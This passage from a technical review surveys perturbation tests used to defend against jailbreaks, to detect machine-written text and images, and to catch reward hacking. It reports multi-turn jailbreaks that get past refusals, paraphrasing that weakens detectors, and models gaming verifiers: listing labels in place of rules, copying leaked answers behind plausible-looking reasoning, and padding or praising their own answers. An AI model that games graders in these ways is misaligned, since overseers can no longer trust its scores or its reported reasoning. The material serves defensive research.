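SmoothLLM normally answers a perturbed copy of the user's question, so its noise also affects harmless questions. Robey and colleagues measured this on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. With 5% patches and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. With 5% swaps and two copies, it fell to 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. On OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test, 5% swaps cut accuracy from 33.8% to between 22.8% and 24.8%, no better than guessing. Robey and colleagues describe the results on this test as particularly close to the undefended ones, but the undefended model scored only about nine points above guessing.

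An obvious remedy is to use the noisy copies only for the vote and then answer the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried a version of this and report that it restored normal performance without weakening the defence. But under the rule they describe, the system answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. A fragile suffix fails in most of the noisy copies, so the vote would find no jailbreak and the system would give the harmful answer. The reported results make sense only if the actual rule was different.

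Lin and colleagues' defence answers the original prompt if the model complies with most of the noisy copies, and refuses otherwise. It also repairs each copy before the vote, using a small neural network to choose an operation such as correcting the spelling, paraphrasing or summarizing. On Vicuna, this system followed 36.7% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 38.1% without a defence, and cut GCG's success rate to 0% and PAIR's to 20%. Lin and colleagues tested the system without repair only on attacks, so it is unclear how much of the improvement on ordinary instructions comes from repair and how much from answering the original prompt.

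Voting is also slower. On Llama 2, ten copies with repair took 7.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single query. Two copies took 1.6 seconds and were almost as effective as ten against GCG.

### Fluent attacks on models from 2026

Pratap and colleagues tested these defences in August 2026 on six open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and Granite 4.1. They used 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public forums and collections. Four of the models refused every prompt even without a defence. Phi-4 complied with 24% and Granite with 56%, so the average compliance rate across the six models was 13.3%.

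The average was 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with a defence that paraphrases the prompt. A perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas had already warned that their method fails on prompts written by people.

The largest increase among the 30 comparisons was on Phi-4, where SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise disguises a request just enough to get it past a weak refusal. The increase is statistically significant on its own (*p* ≈ 0.03), but they did not correct for making 30 comparisons. The success rates also vary for reasons other than the defences. Gemma's rose from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter, even though the filter never raised an alarm and so couldn't have changed any responses. The results are good evidence that character noise doesn't stop fluent jailbreaks,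 but weak evidence that it makes them more effective.

Attackers can also spread a request over several harmless-looking messages, which leaves no single prompt to test by perturbation. DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts but complied in 75.7% of conversations that split the request into four turns.

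## Text sampled from language models

A language model ordinarily generates text by drawing each next token at random according to its probabilities. Unlike GCG and PAIR, this involves no search for text that has a particular effect on a model. Mitchell and colleagues found that passages generated this way lose log-probability when another program rewords them slightly, while human-written passages lose much less. This fragility, which their test DetectGPT measures, needs a different explanation because the text isn't an optimized artifact in the usual sense.

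### DetectGPT

DetectGPT makes rewrites of a passage, for example 100, by removing 15% of the words and having T5 fill the gaps. It then subtracts the rewrites' average log-probability under the suspected model from the passage's own. Mitchell and colleagues call the difference the *perturbation discrepancy*. DetectGPT divides it by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities and flags the passage as model-generated if the result is above a threshold.

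Here is an example with invented log-probabilities and only four rewrites per passage:

| Writer | Passage | Rewrites | Average of rewrites | Drop | Standard deviation | Normalized drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | −210 | −218, −224, −214, −228 | −221 | 11 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Human | −260 | −255, −266, −259, −264 | −261 | 1 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

A threshold of 1 would flag only the model's passage. Dividing by the standard deviation typically raised the AUROC by about 0.02.

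For the main experiment, Mitchell and colleagues gave a language model the first 30 tokens of each of 500 news articles and let it continue. They did the same with Wikipedia paragraphs from the SQuAD dataset and with stories from Reddit. The table shows the AUROC for the smallest and the largest of the five models, next to that of the best earlier method that also needs no training.

| Text | GPT-2: DetectGPT | GPT-2: best earlier method | GPT-NeoX: DetectGPT | GPT-NeoX: best earlier method |
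|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Stories | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

DetectGPT's often-quoted improvement in AUROC from 0.81 to 0.95 is the largest in the experiment. On Wikipedia paragraphs, its AUROC fell from 0.97 for the mid-sized GPT-Neo to 0.90 for GPT-J and 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. One possible reason is that larger models memorize more of Wikipedia, so the human-written paragraphs also lose log-probability when T5 rewords them.

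The rewrites have to be plausible. The test performed poorly when random tokens filled the gaps, because random words lower the log-probability of almost any passage, whether a person or a model wrote it. Larger versions of T5 gave better results.

### From the drop to the Hessian

The earlier argument about hilltops showed that small random changes lower a smooth score by an amount proportional to its curvature. Mitchell and colleagues reach the same result with *Hutchinson's trace estimator*. For any square matrix *A* and a random vector *z* whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1,

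tr(*A*) = E[*z*ᵀ*A* *z*]

where E stands for the average over *z*. As before, the terms off the diagonal average zero, which leaves the sum of the diagonal entries.

Now let *A* be the Hessian *H* of the log-probability *f*. The quantity *z*ᵀ*H* *z* is the curvature of *f* along the direction *z*, and three values of *f* are enough to estimate it:

*z*ᵀ*H* *z* ≈ [*f*(*x* + *hz*) + *f*(*x* − *hz*) − 2*f*(*x*)] / *h*²

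Set the step size *h* to 1 and average over *z*. If *z* and −*z* are equally likely, *f*(*x* + *z*) and *f*(*x* − *z*) have the same average, so

−½ tr(*H*) ≈ *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*x* + *z*)]

The right-hand side is the perturbation discrepancy, with *x* + *z* in place of a rewrite.

Text is discrete, so Mitchell and colleagues treat a passage's meaning as a point in a continuous space and a rewrite by T5 as a small random step away from it. But a step of size 1 may not be small, and T5's steps are probably not symmetric, since T5 tends to replace unusual words with common ones. If the steps favor a direction, the slope of *f* no longer cancels, and the drop reflects both slope and curvature. The derivation therefore motivates the test better than it describes what the test measures.

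### Sampling is not maximizing

A random sample is usually not the most probable text the model could produce, and it doesn't have to be at a local maximum of probability. Its log-probability drops after small changes for a simpler reason, which is that the replacement words come from another model with different probabilities. Suppose that at one point in a sentence the first model gives "big" a probability of 60%, "large" 30% and "vast" 10%. Over many samples, the log-probability of the chosen word averages −0.90. If T5 then refills the gap with "big" 30% of the time, "large" 40% and "vast" 30%, the average under the first model falls by 0.43 to −1.33, although no search took place.

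The drop occurs because the two models give words different probabilities. If the refill used the first model's own probabilities, the average would stay at −0.90 and there would be no drop. There would also be no drop if a human writer happened to choose words in the same proportions as T5, because the average would be −1.33 both before and after the rewrite. DetectGPT therefore measures how much better a passage fits the suspected model's probabilities than T5's rewrites do. Mitchell and colleagues similarly compare a model's tendency to use particular phrasings to an unintended watermark.

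Smooth distributions behave the same way. If a probability density *p* fades to zero at the edges, integration by parts gives, for samples from *p*,

E[tr(*H*)] = −E[‖∇ log *p*‖²]

Samples from a density lie, on average, where the log-density curves downward, unless the density is completely flat. In a bell curve with variance 1, for example, the log-density has a curvature of −1 everywhere, not only at the peak. Negative curvature around a sample is therefore no evidence that the sample came from a search for a maximum.

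### Fast-DetectGPT

DetectGPT has to run the scoring model on every rewrite. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewrites with alternative tokens. At each position, their method takes the model's probabilities given the passage's actual preceding text and draws alternatives from them. The next position again uses the original text, so the alternatives never affect one another. A single run of the model supplies all the probabilities, and the score is

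[log *p*(*x*) − μ] / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the alternatives' total log-probability. The method can draw 10,000 sets of alternatives or calculate both numbers exactly.

If one model does both the drawing and the scoring, −μ is the sum of the entropies at all positions, so the numerator is log-probability plus entropy. In the example above, the entropy is 0.90, so "big" contributes −0.51 + 0.90 = 0.39 and "vast" contributes −2.30 + 0.90 = −1.40. A passage scores high if its tokens are more probable than expected given the model's uncertainty.

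Bao and colleagues' test took 233 seconds to do a job that took DetectGPT 22 hours. Across five models and three kinds of text, its average AUROC was 0.989, compared with 0.955 for DetectGPT. Log-probability alone reached 0.868. Entropy alone reached 0.505, which is about chance, but it is valuable as a correction to log-probability. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so the test used two small open models to score its text and reached an AUROC of 0.906, compared with 0.623 for DetectGPT. The test also caught 87% of stories by ChatGPT at a false positive rate of 1%.

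Bao and colleagues report typical scores of about 3 for machine-written text and about 0 for human text. But when a model samples strictly according to its probabilities and then scores its own text, the numerator of the score averages exactly zero, because the actual token and the alternatives come from the same distribution. If the source model did the scoring, something in the generation must have favored likely tokens, such as a cut-off that removes rare ones.

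### Temperature, training and the direction of the signal

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. The software divides the logits by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of "big", "large" and "vast" become 78%, 20% and 2%. The average log-probability of the sampled word, measured with the original probabilities, rises from −0.90 to −0.69, which is 0.21 above the average for the alternatives.

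Low temperature is a mild form of optimization for log-probability, and it makes generated text easier to detect. At a temperature of 0.8, Fast-DetectGPT closed 99% of the gap between DetectGPT's AUROC and a perfect score. Mitchell and colleagues found that detection also became slightly easier on average when the generator sampled only from the most probable tokens.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities. If the trained model scores its own samples at a temperature of 1, Fast-DetectGPT's numerator still averages zero. If a different model scores them, the result depends on whether the rewarded answers are also probable under that model.

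*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026), a benchmark, reports a "polarity inversion" in perplexity. The median perplexity of machine-written answers was 24% to 45% of the human median, and a test that flagged low perplexity had an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.93. Earlier detectors, including the log-probability baseline that Mitchell and colleagues used, already assumed that machine text has lower perplexity. Baidya and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive, but it is surprising only to someone who expects machine text to be hard to predict, as GCG's suffixes are. The benchmark's machine text came from two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B. The Mistral answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with rare tokens removed, which by itself lowers perplexity.

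*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (Tang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports a real inversion. It used Falcon-7B, an open model from 2023, to compute log-probabilities for texts by eight newer generators. Texts by GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had a higher average log-probability per token than human texts in 78% of pairs. Texts by the smaller GPT-OSS-20B did so in only 3%. A detector that flags predictable text would therefore rank the smaller model's text as more human than the human text in almost every pair. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the difference between the two models, so it doesn't show how much is due to reinforcement learning.

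### The scoring model

DetectGPT works best when the model scoring a passage also wrote it. Ong and Quek (2024), in *Applying Ensemble Methods to Model-Agnostic Machine-Generated Text Detection*, tested it on English and German news with three small generators. The AUROC was between 0.93 and 1 when the generator also did the scoring, but 0.25 when GPT-2 Medium scored English text by GPT-Neo. An AUROC of 0.25 means that the human text was more fragile than the machine text in three out of four pairs.

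Averaging the results of several scoring models helps a little. With the true source excluded, a single scoring model had an average AUROC of 0.61, and the mean of all the models' results had an AUROC of 0.73. Ong and Quek reached 0.94 by training a classifier on these results, but the classifier needs labeled text from the same source.

Fast-DetectGPT's correction for entropy is valuable when the scoring model matches the source of the text, but it can make detection worse when they don't match, as can happen when the source is unknown. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) reports that Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.736 on one collection of texts from many models and 0.670 on another, while plain log-probability had 0.820 and 0.781. At a false positive rate of 5%, log-probability caught more of the machine texts in the first collection (49%, against 30% for Fast-DetectGPT) but fewer in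 the second (8%, against 25%).

Training the scorer further also affects the result. On one of the datasets Tang and colleagues used, replacing Falcon-7B with a version trained to follow instructions lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.43 to 0.21 on the same texts.

### Paraphrase

Paraphrasing replaces some of the word choices that show a model wrote the text. When Mitchell and colleagues replaced random five-word spans with text from T5, DetectGPT's AUROC stayed above 0.8 until almost a quarter of the text had been replaced. These replacements are a weak imitation of an editor's changes, because they weren't chosen to make the text sound human.

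Tang and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on HART, a collection in which models, software tools and people had rewritten machine drafts to sound more human. The detector distinguished the original drafts from human text with an AUROC of 0.908, which fell to 0.619 for the rewritten drafts. On another collection, the effect depended on the kind of rewriting. Having a model polish the drafts lowered the AUROC from 0.694 to 0.409, while having it expand them raised the AUROC to 0.882.

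Rewriting by a model also adds that model's own habits. Baidya and colleagues had a small language model lightly reword ChatGPT's answers, then tested five trained classifiers on them across two datasets. The AUROC rose in nine of the ten comparisons. Heavier rewriting, which added informal language and small mistakes, lowered it again in most cases. These classifiers don't use perturbations, but the result is a reason not to assume that every paraphrase hides a text's origin.

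### Changing the context instead of the text

Tang and colleagues keep the passage unchanged and vary how much of the preceding text the scoring model receives. Their method, context perturbation discrepancy (CPD), computes each token's log-probability twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the previous token. The difference is how much the earlier context raises the token's log-probability.

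Part of that gain is predictable. Suppose the full context gives "big", "large" and "vast" probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the short context gives them 30%, 30% and 40%. The gains are then 0.69, 0 and −1.39. Their average, weighted by the full-context probabilities, is 0.28. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. CPD subtracts it from the observed gain, so "big" contributes 0.42 and "vast" contributes −1.66. CPD then adds up these values over the whole passage and divides by the standard deviation expected under the model.

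Most of the method's ability to separate machine text from human text comes from the subtraction. On three collections of texts, the AUROC was 0.942, 0.919 and 0.983 with the subtraction, and 0.584, 0.588 and 0.655 without it. The unadjusted gain is the simplest measure of fragility, how far the log-probability falls when the context is missing, and it barely separates the two kinds of text on its own. The subtraction shows whether that fall is larger than the scoring model's probabilities imply.

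Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.470, 0.694 and 0.908 on the same collections. CPD also performed better on edited text. Its AUROC was 0.908 on the rewritten machine drafts in HART, and its scores depended more on who had written the draft than on who had produced the final wording. But at a false positive rate of 5%, it detected only 37% of the texts by GPT-OSS-20B, compared with at least 82% for each of the other seven generators. On one collection, deleting some characters from machine texts lowered the share it detected from 66% to 21%.

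Like Fast-DetectGPT, CPD can miss text sampled from its own scoring model. Tang and colleagues show that a token's adjusted gain averages zero if the token comes from the scoring model's own distribution. With Falcon-7B as the scorer, human texts in one collection averaged 0.06 and machine texts 4.57. A text sampled from Falcon-7B at a temperature of 1 should score near zero, so CPD would probably classify it as human. The test detects a difference between current chatbots and an older base model rather than a property of all sampled text.

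Jiang and colleagues instead add context by putting an instruction in front of the passage. Even a generic instruction, "Make this text more formal and professional:", changes the log-probability of machine and human text by different amounts. This change separates the two groups better than log-probability alone. Their full method learns one artificial context for each group and compares how well each context predicts a passage. It reached AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.957 on the collections where Fast-DetectGPT had 0.736 and 0.670, but it needs labeled examples for training.

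### Noise tests for generated images

*RIGID* (He, Chen and Ho, 2024) proposes a test for generated images that needs neither the generator nor any generated examples. It uses DINOv2, a network trained on unlabeled images, to turn a picture into a list of numbers called features. The test adds slight Gaussian noise to the picture and computes the cosine similarity between the features before and after, which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It flags the picture as generated if the similarity is below a threshold, such as the value that 95% of real photos exceed.

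AUROC averaged 0.867 across nine generators trained on ImageNet, and ranged from 0.721 to 0.939. He et al. found the difference between real and generated images much less obvious with two other networks, so the difference depends on DINOv2 as well as on the images.

The test has been interpreted as a comparison of gradients. But the similarity between a picture and its noisy copy is exactly 1 without noise and can't go higher, so every picture, real or generated, starts at a peak where the gradient is zero. For weak noise, the drop in similarity depends on how sharp that peak is, which depends on how fast the features change with the pixels. The generators in these experiments weren't trained to make the peak sharp or flat, so any difference is a by-product of how they generate pictures.

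That by-product varies between generators. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, tested their own version of RIGID on 800 photos and 700 pictures from seven generators. The table shows the AUROC at three noise levels, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.446 |
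| GLIDE | 0.973 | 0.823 | 0.394 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.149 |
| All seven | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.361 |

At a noise level of 0.05, the average similarity was 0.947 for photos, 0.811 for BigGAN and 0.957 for Stable Diffusion, so the Stable Diffusion pictures moved less than the photos. At 0.3, the direction reversed for six of the seven generators. The photos were JPEG files and the generated pictures were not, but the reversal for Stable Diffusion remained when everything was saved in the same format. Zhou and Wang suggest that Stable Diffusion's final decoding step produces locally smooth pictures, which noise disturbs less, but they haven't tested this explanation.

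Later methods mostly change the perturbation or where they measure its effect. *Understanding and Improving Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detections with Vision Foundation Models* (2024) uses blur as well as noise. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) disturbs only the fine detail and averages the result over patches of the picture. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) also disturbs fine detail, but compares features from a middle layer of the network. It evaluates only how well the scores rank pictures and leaves the choice of threshold to future work.

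*Intermediate Representations are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors* (2026) searches over layers, kinds of perturbation and strengths, and gets its best results with out-of-focus blur at the seventh of eight levels, whereas RIGID uses slight noise. With a setting that works for known generators, the score may run in the opposite direction for a new one. Zhou and Wang recommend checking the score's direction for each family of generators before choosing a threshold, but a tester can't do this for a generator that nobody has identified yet.

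## Reward-hacked responses

Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring answers, whether they score well because they are good or because the grader has a flaw. A reward-hacked answer is therefore a product of optimization, and a small change might make it stop scoring well. The passages that DetectGPT tries to detect, by contrast, come from ordinary sampling, which doesn't search for a high score.

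The score depends on the task, the response and the grader, and a tester can change any of the three. For a math problem, the tester could change the names in the problem, reword the answer, or have a different program grade it. A hack that fails under one of these changes can easily still work under the other two.

### What the change has to keep and break

Suppose the grader returns only pass or fail, and the tester flags every answer that passed before the change and fails after it. Let *a* be the probability that an honest solution still passes after the change, and *b* the probability that a hack does. The test then wrongly flags 1 − *a* of the honest solutions and catches 1 − *b* of the hacks. It beats random flagging only if *a* is greater than *b*, and is reliable only if *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0. A reliable test therefore needs a change that breaks what the hacks exploited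 while preserving what the designers wanted to reward.

Repeating the test helps if every new change gives a hack another chance to fail. With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.7, a single change catches 30% of hacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest solutions. Making ten independent changes and flagging any answer that fails at least once catches 97% of hacks and wrongly flags about 10% of honest solutions. As with jailbreak suffixes, repetition doesn't help if the same 70% of hacks survive every change.

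False alarms also make up a larger share of flagged answers as hacks become rarer. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If 200 of 1,000 passing answers are hacks, the ten independent changes flag 194 hacks and 77 honest solutions. If only 20 are hacks, they flag 19 hacks and 94 honest solutions.

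### Renaming the objects in a task

*Isomorphic Perturbation Testing* changes the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduced it with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists facts about some trains, such as the colors of their cars, and the direction each train travels. The model has to write a short general rule that explains the directions.

In a tiny puzzle, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A shortcut is to list the labels: train0 goes east, train1 goes west. A grader that only checks the direction of each train accepts both answers. The test separates them as follows:

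1. Check the answer on the original puzzle.
2. Rename every train and car consistently, so that train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1. Leave properties such as "red" unchanged.
3. Check the same answer on the renamed puzzle. If it passed the first check and fails this one, count it as a shortcut.

The rule about red cars still works in the renamed puzzle because it contains no names. The list fails because it refers to train0, which no longer exists. The test separates these two kinds of answer clearly because *a* is exactly 1 and *b* is exactly 0. It needs only the answer the model has already given.

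Renaming the objects in a problem exposes even lists of specific cases that look like general rules. In one of GPT-5's answers, a train goes east if it has any of a series of cars, from car0_1 to car10_1. This condition works only because it names particular cars.

Helff and colleagues gave a range of models 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Some models had trained with *verifiable rewards*, meaning that a program checked their answers during reinforcement learning. None of the eight models without such training produced any shortcuts. GPT-5-mini, which Helff and colleagues presume had such training, produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all models, the ten easier levels had 40 shortcuts and the ten harder ones had 458.

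The shortcuts can reverse the ranking of models. The table shows results on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the score a grader would report if it checked only the original labels.

| Model | Passed after renaming | Passed only with the original names | Total on the original puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
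| GPT-4.5 Preview | 2% | 0% | 2% |

GPT-5-nano ranked first on the original puzzles, although it found a real rule for only 3% of them. This small model produced 368 of the study's roughly 500 shortcuts, so the totals by difficulty mostly reflect its behavior.

Training with verifiable rewards doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, two open models trained this way, produced none. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, produced 13. This fits the idea that longer optimization exposes more flaws in the grader, but it is only one comparison.

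Helff and colleagues tested only these train puzzles and leave open how far the results extend to other kinds of reasoning. The method needs a task in which names don't matter, and in many tasks they do. For example, replacing "Paris" in a geography question changes the correct answer. Even in the train puzzles, a shortcut could survive if the answer listed the eastbound trains by description, such as "has a short red car and a long blue one", instead of by name. Renaming leaves descriptions unchanged, so this list would pass. Testing the answer on new trains that follow the same hidden rule would probably expose the shortcut.

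### Leaked answers and shortened reasoning

A tester who knows what a model might be exploiting can change just that part of the task. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on math problems in which the correct answer also appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy it. To identify the hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the number with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed. This is stricter than deleting the number, because a wrong number can also lead the model to a wrong answer.

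The hacks were hard to spot by reading, since the models still wrote out plausible reasoning before giving the copied answer. For some models, the flaw was instead a grader that accepted any negative number. One of them worked through a counting problem, reached 115,200 and put a minus sign in front of it.

Testers often don't know what the flaw is. For this case, Wang and colleagues developed TRACE, which changes the model's reasoning instead of the task:

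1. Cut the written reasoning off at several points, for example after 25%, 50% and 75%.
2. At each point, make the model answer immediately. For math problems, do this five times and record the share of answers that earn the reward.
3. Plot this share against the percentage of the reasoning that the model kept, and compute the area under the curve.
4. Flag the response if the area is larger than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

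Suppose a model that copies a leaked answer earns the reward 80% of the time with no reasoning and 100% of the time from the 25% mark on, which gives an area of 0.975. An honest model might earn nothing up to the 25% mark, then 20%, 40% and 100% at the remaining marks, for an area of 0.275. The honest answer is the fragile one here because it depends on the reasoning that the tester removed. TRACE therefore belongs with the tests for excessive stability, like STRIP's test for backdoor triggers.

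Wang and colleagues compared TRACE with a larger language model that checked the full reasoning for signs of cheating. They measured both with the F1 score, which combines the share of hacks caught with the share of flags that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. In one experiment, they mixed responses to prompts with and without a leaked answer. On math, TRACE scored close to 1 and the larger model about 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6, while the larger model stayed below 0.1.

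A language model asked to compare responses grouped by TRACE score correctly identified the problem IDs as the flaw. The test is therefore useful for finding a leak in training data, which a tester can then check directly by changing the leaked answer.

TRACE depends on the hack needing less reasoning than solving the task. If a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, or solves an easy problem early and keeps writing, an honest response looks like a hack. A small model trained on one of the programming flaws skipped the reasoning, so there was none to cut. If the model was already cheating before reinforcement learning, its average score sets the threshold too high.

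### Rewording the response

A reward model that has learned human preferences is harder to check than a program, because its flaws can lie in almost any feature of a text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models with 28 kinds of change to prompts and answers, including paraphrases, typing errors, spaces around punctuation marks, and shorter variable names in code. Each test item pairs a better answer with a worse one. Most changes affect both answers in the same way, so a good reward model should still prefer the better one.

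In the benchmark's math problems, the better answer always had its result in a box, and the worse answer always had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from more than 95% to 73%. The model had apparently learned to favor the box as well as the correct answer, and reinforcement learning against it could have exploited this preference.

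Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, with a paraphrase *y*′ and a human rating *r*, the training minimizes

(*R*(*x*, *y*) − *r*)² + α · (*R*(*x*, *y*) − *R*(*x*, *y*′))²

where *R* is the reward model's score. The first term rewards agreement with people, and the second penalizes any difference between an answer and its paraphrase. Wu and colleagues set α to 10, which gives the second term a lot of weight. The table shows how often each model preferred the better answer, before and after the changes.

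| Kind of prompt | Standard training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Math and code | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Paraphrase training made the model more stable on all four kinds of prompt, even under changes that look nothing like a paraphrase. But on safety prompts, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the standard one both before and after the changes.

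Wu and colleagues changed the wording of ordinary benchmark answers, which no search had selected for a high reward, and the scores still shifted. This is closer to a measure of how often a fragility test would raise false alarms, and it looks bad for a detector. They didn't measure whether over-optimized answers lose more, so these results don't show that reward-hacked answers are especially fragile.

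There is reason to expect selected answers to lose more of their score than typical answers when paraphrased. Part of a winner's score is luck, as in the best-of-1,000 example, and a paraphrase may remove some of it. But in that example, an unselected answer with an equally high score contains just as much luck on average. An experiment would therefore have to compare selected answers both with typical answers and with unselected answers that score equally high. Otherwise, the test might add little to flagging high scores.

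Wu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They used a standard reward model and a paraphrase-trained one to each pick the best of 64 answers, then had a separate language model compare the picks. The paraphrase-trained model's picks won up to 59% of the comparisons. This may be because some of the standard model's picks scored highly due to wording that a paraphrase would have changed, but the paraphrase training may also have improved the reward model in other ways.

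### Changing the grader

A program that passes because its tests are weak will normally pass them again if they are rerun, but a different set of tests can expose it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied short programming tasks that come with about three tests each and compared those tests with a larger set of about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Zhang counted a program as a "false pass" if it passed the original tests but failed the larger set.

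Switching to the larger test set doesn't preserve everything the designers wanted, so a detector based on it would often flag acceptable programs. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes that earned a reward while one small model trained on the original tests, and confirmed that the code was wrong in only 47.6% of them. Many of the other programs failed because of quirks in the additional tests.

The false passes also weren't clearly a product of optimization. Their rate held steady after the first few training steps, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. Most were ordinary mistakes that the weak tests happened to miss. Changing the tests shows that a program shouldn't have passed, but not that training taught the model to exploit the tests.

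Learned reward models provide better evidence that optimization itself matters. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models differed only in their random starting points, either for pretraining on general text or for later training on human preferences, and had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

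Eisenstein and colleagues had one reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers, then had other reward models score that answer. The others gave it lower scores than the first model did, especially if their initial training was different. Reinforcement learning against one reward model also made the reward models disagree more about which answers were best. Optimized responses were therefore more fragile than ordinary ones when the grader changed, because part of their score depended on one grader's quirks.

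An *ensemble* uses this fragility as a defense by combining the scores of several reward models, for example by averaging them. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model judging whether the selected summary beat one from the original model. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their initial training and 90% with five that didn't. The judge had learned from the same preference data as the smaller reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

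The ensembles didn't stop every hack. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot to be helpful, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. When they trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made factual errors easier to avoid. All five reward models gave higher scores to responses with these habits, so switching from one model to another would have done very little to reveal them.

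*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this failure mathematically. As an ensemble grows, independent errors average out, and training approaches the result it would have with the average of all possible reward models. If that average is wrong, adding more reward models doesn't help. A perturbation test has the same problem, because swapping one grader for another doesn't remove the errors they share.

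### Hacks that survive

*b* can stay close to 1 because all graders share the same errors, or because the exploited feature may be part of the response's meaning. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a language model that graded answers. The grader gave a bonus for particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. They tried each flaw on two collections of prompts, and training exploited the flaw in six of the eight cases.

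A planted flaw in the reward could do a lot of damage. Training on medical questions without one raised a model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. A paraphrase would probably remove particular words that earned a bonus, but a good one would preserve flattery or self-praise such as "this is a thorough and excellent answer" because it keeps the meaning. PAIR's jailbreaks similarly survive typing errors because they depend on meaning rather than exact wording.

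Wang, Hao and colleagues could identify every hack by comparing scores with and without the bonus. That comparison is an ideal change of grader because the two graders differ only in the planted flaw. Someone testing a real system rarely has a second grader like that.

Padding can even reverse the sign. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked an action. The model had to cite which of ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered in each one.

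One of the flawed graders checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. It did not penalize extra features, and the model learned to cite more of them. The flawed grader's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When Arunkumar and colleagues trained on the true score instead, that score rose to 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs.

Late in training, one explanation cited eight features, although only three determined the decision. Suppose a tester deletes one cited feature at random and has the same flawed grader score the result. The deletion always removes a necessary feature from an honest explanation that cites only those three, but it removes one from the padded explanation only three times in eight. A test for fragility would therefore flag the honest explanation more often than the padded one.

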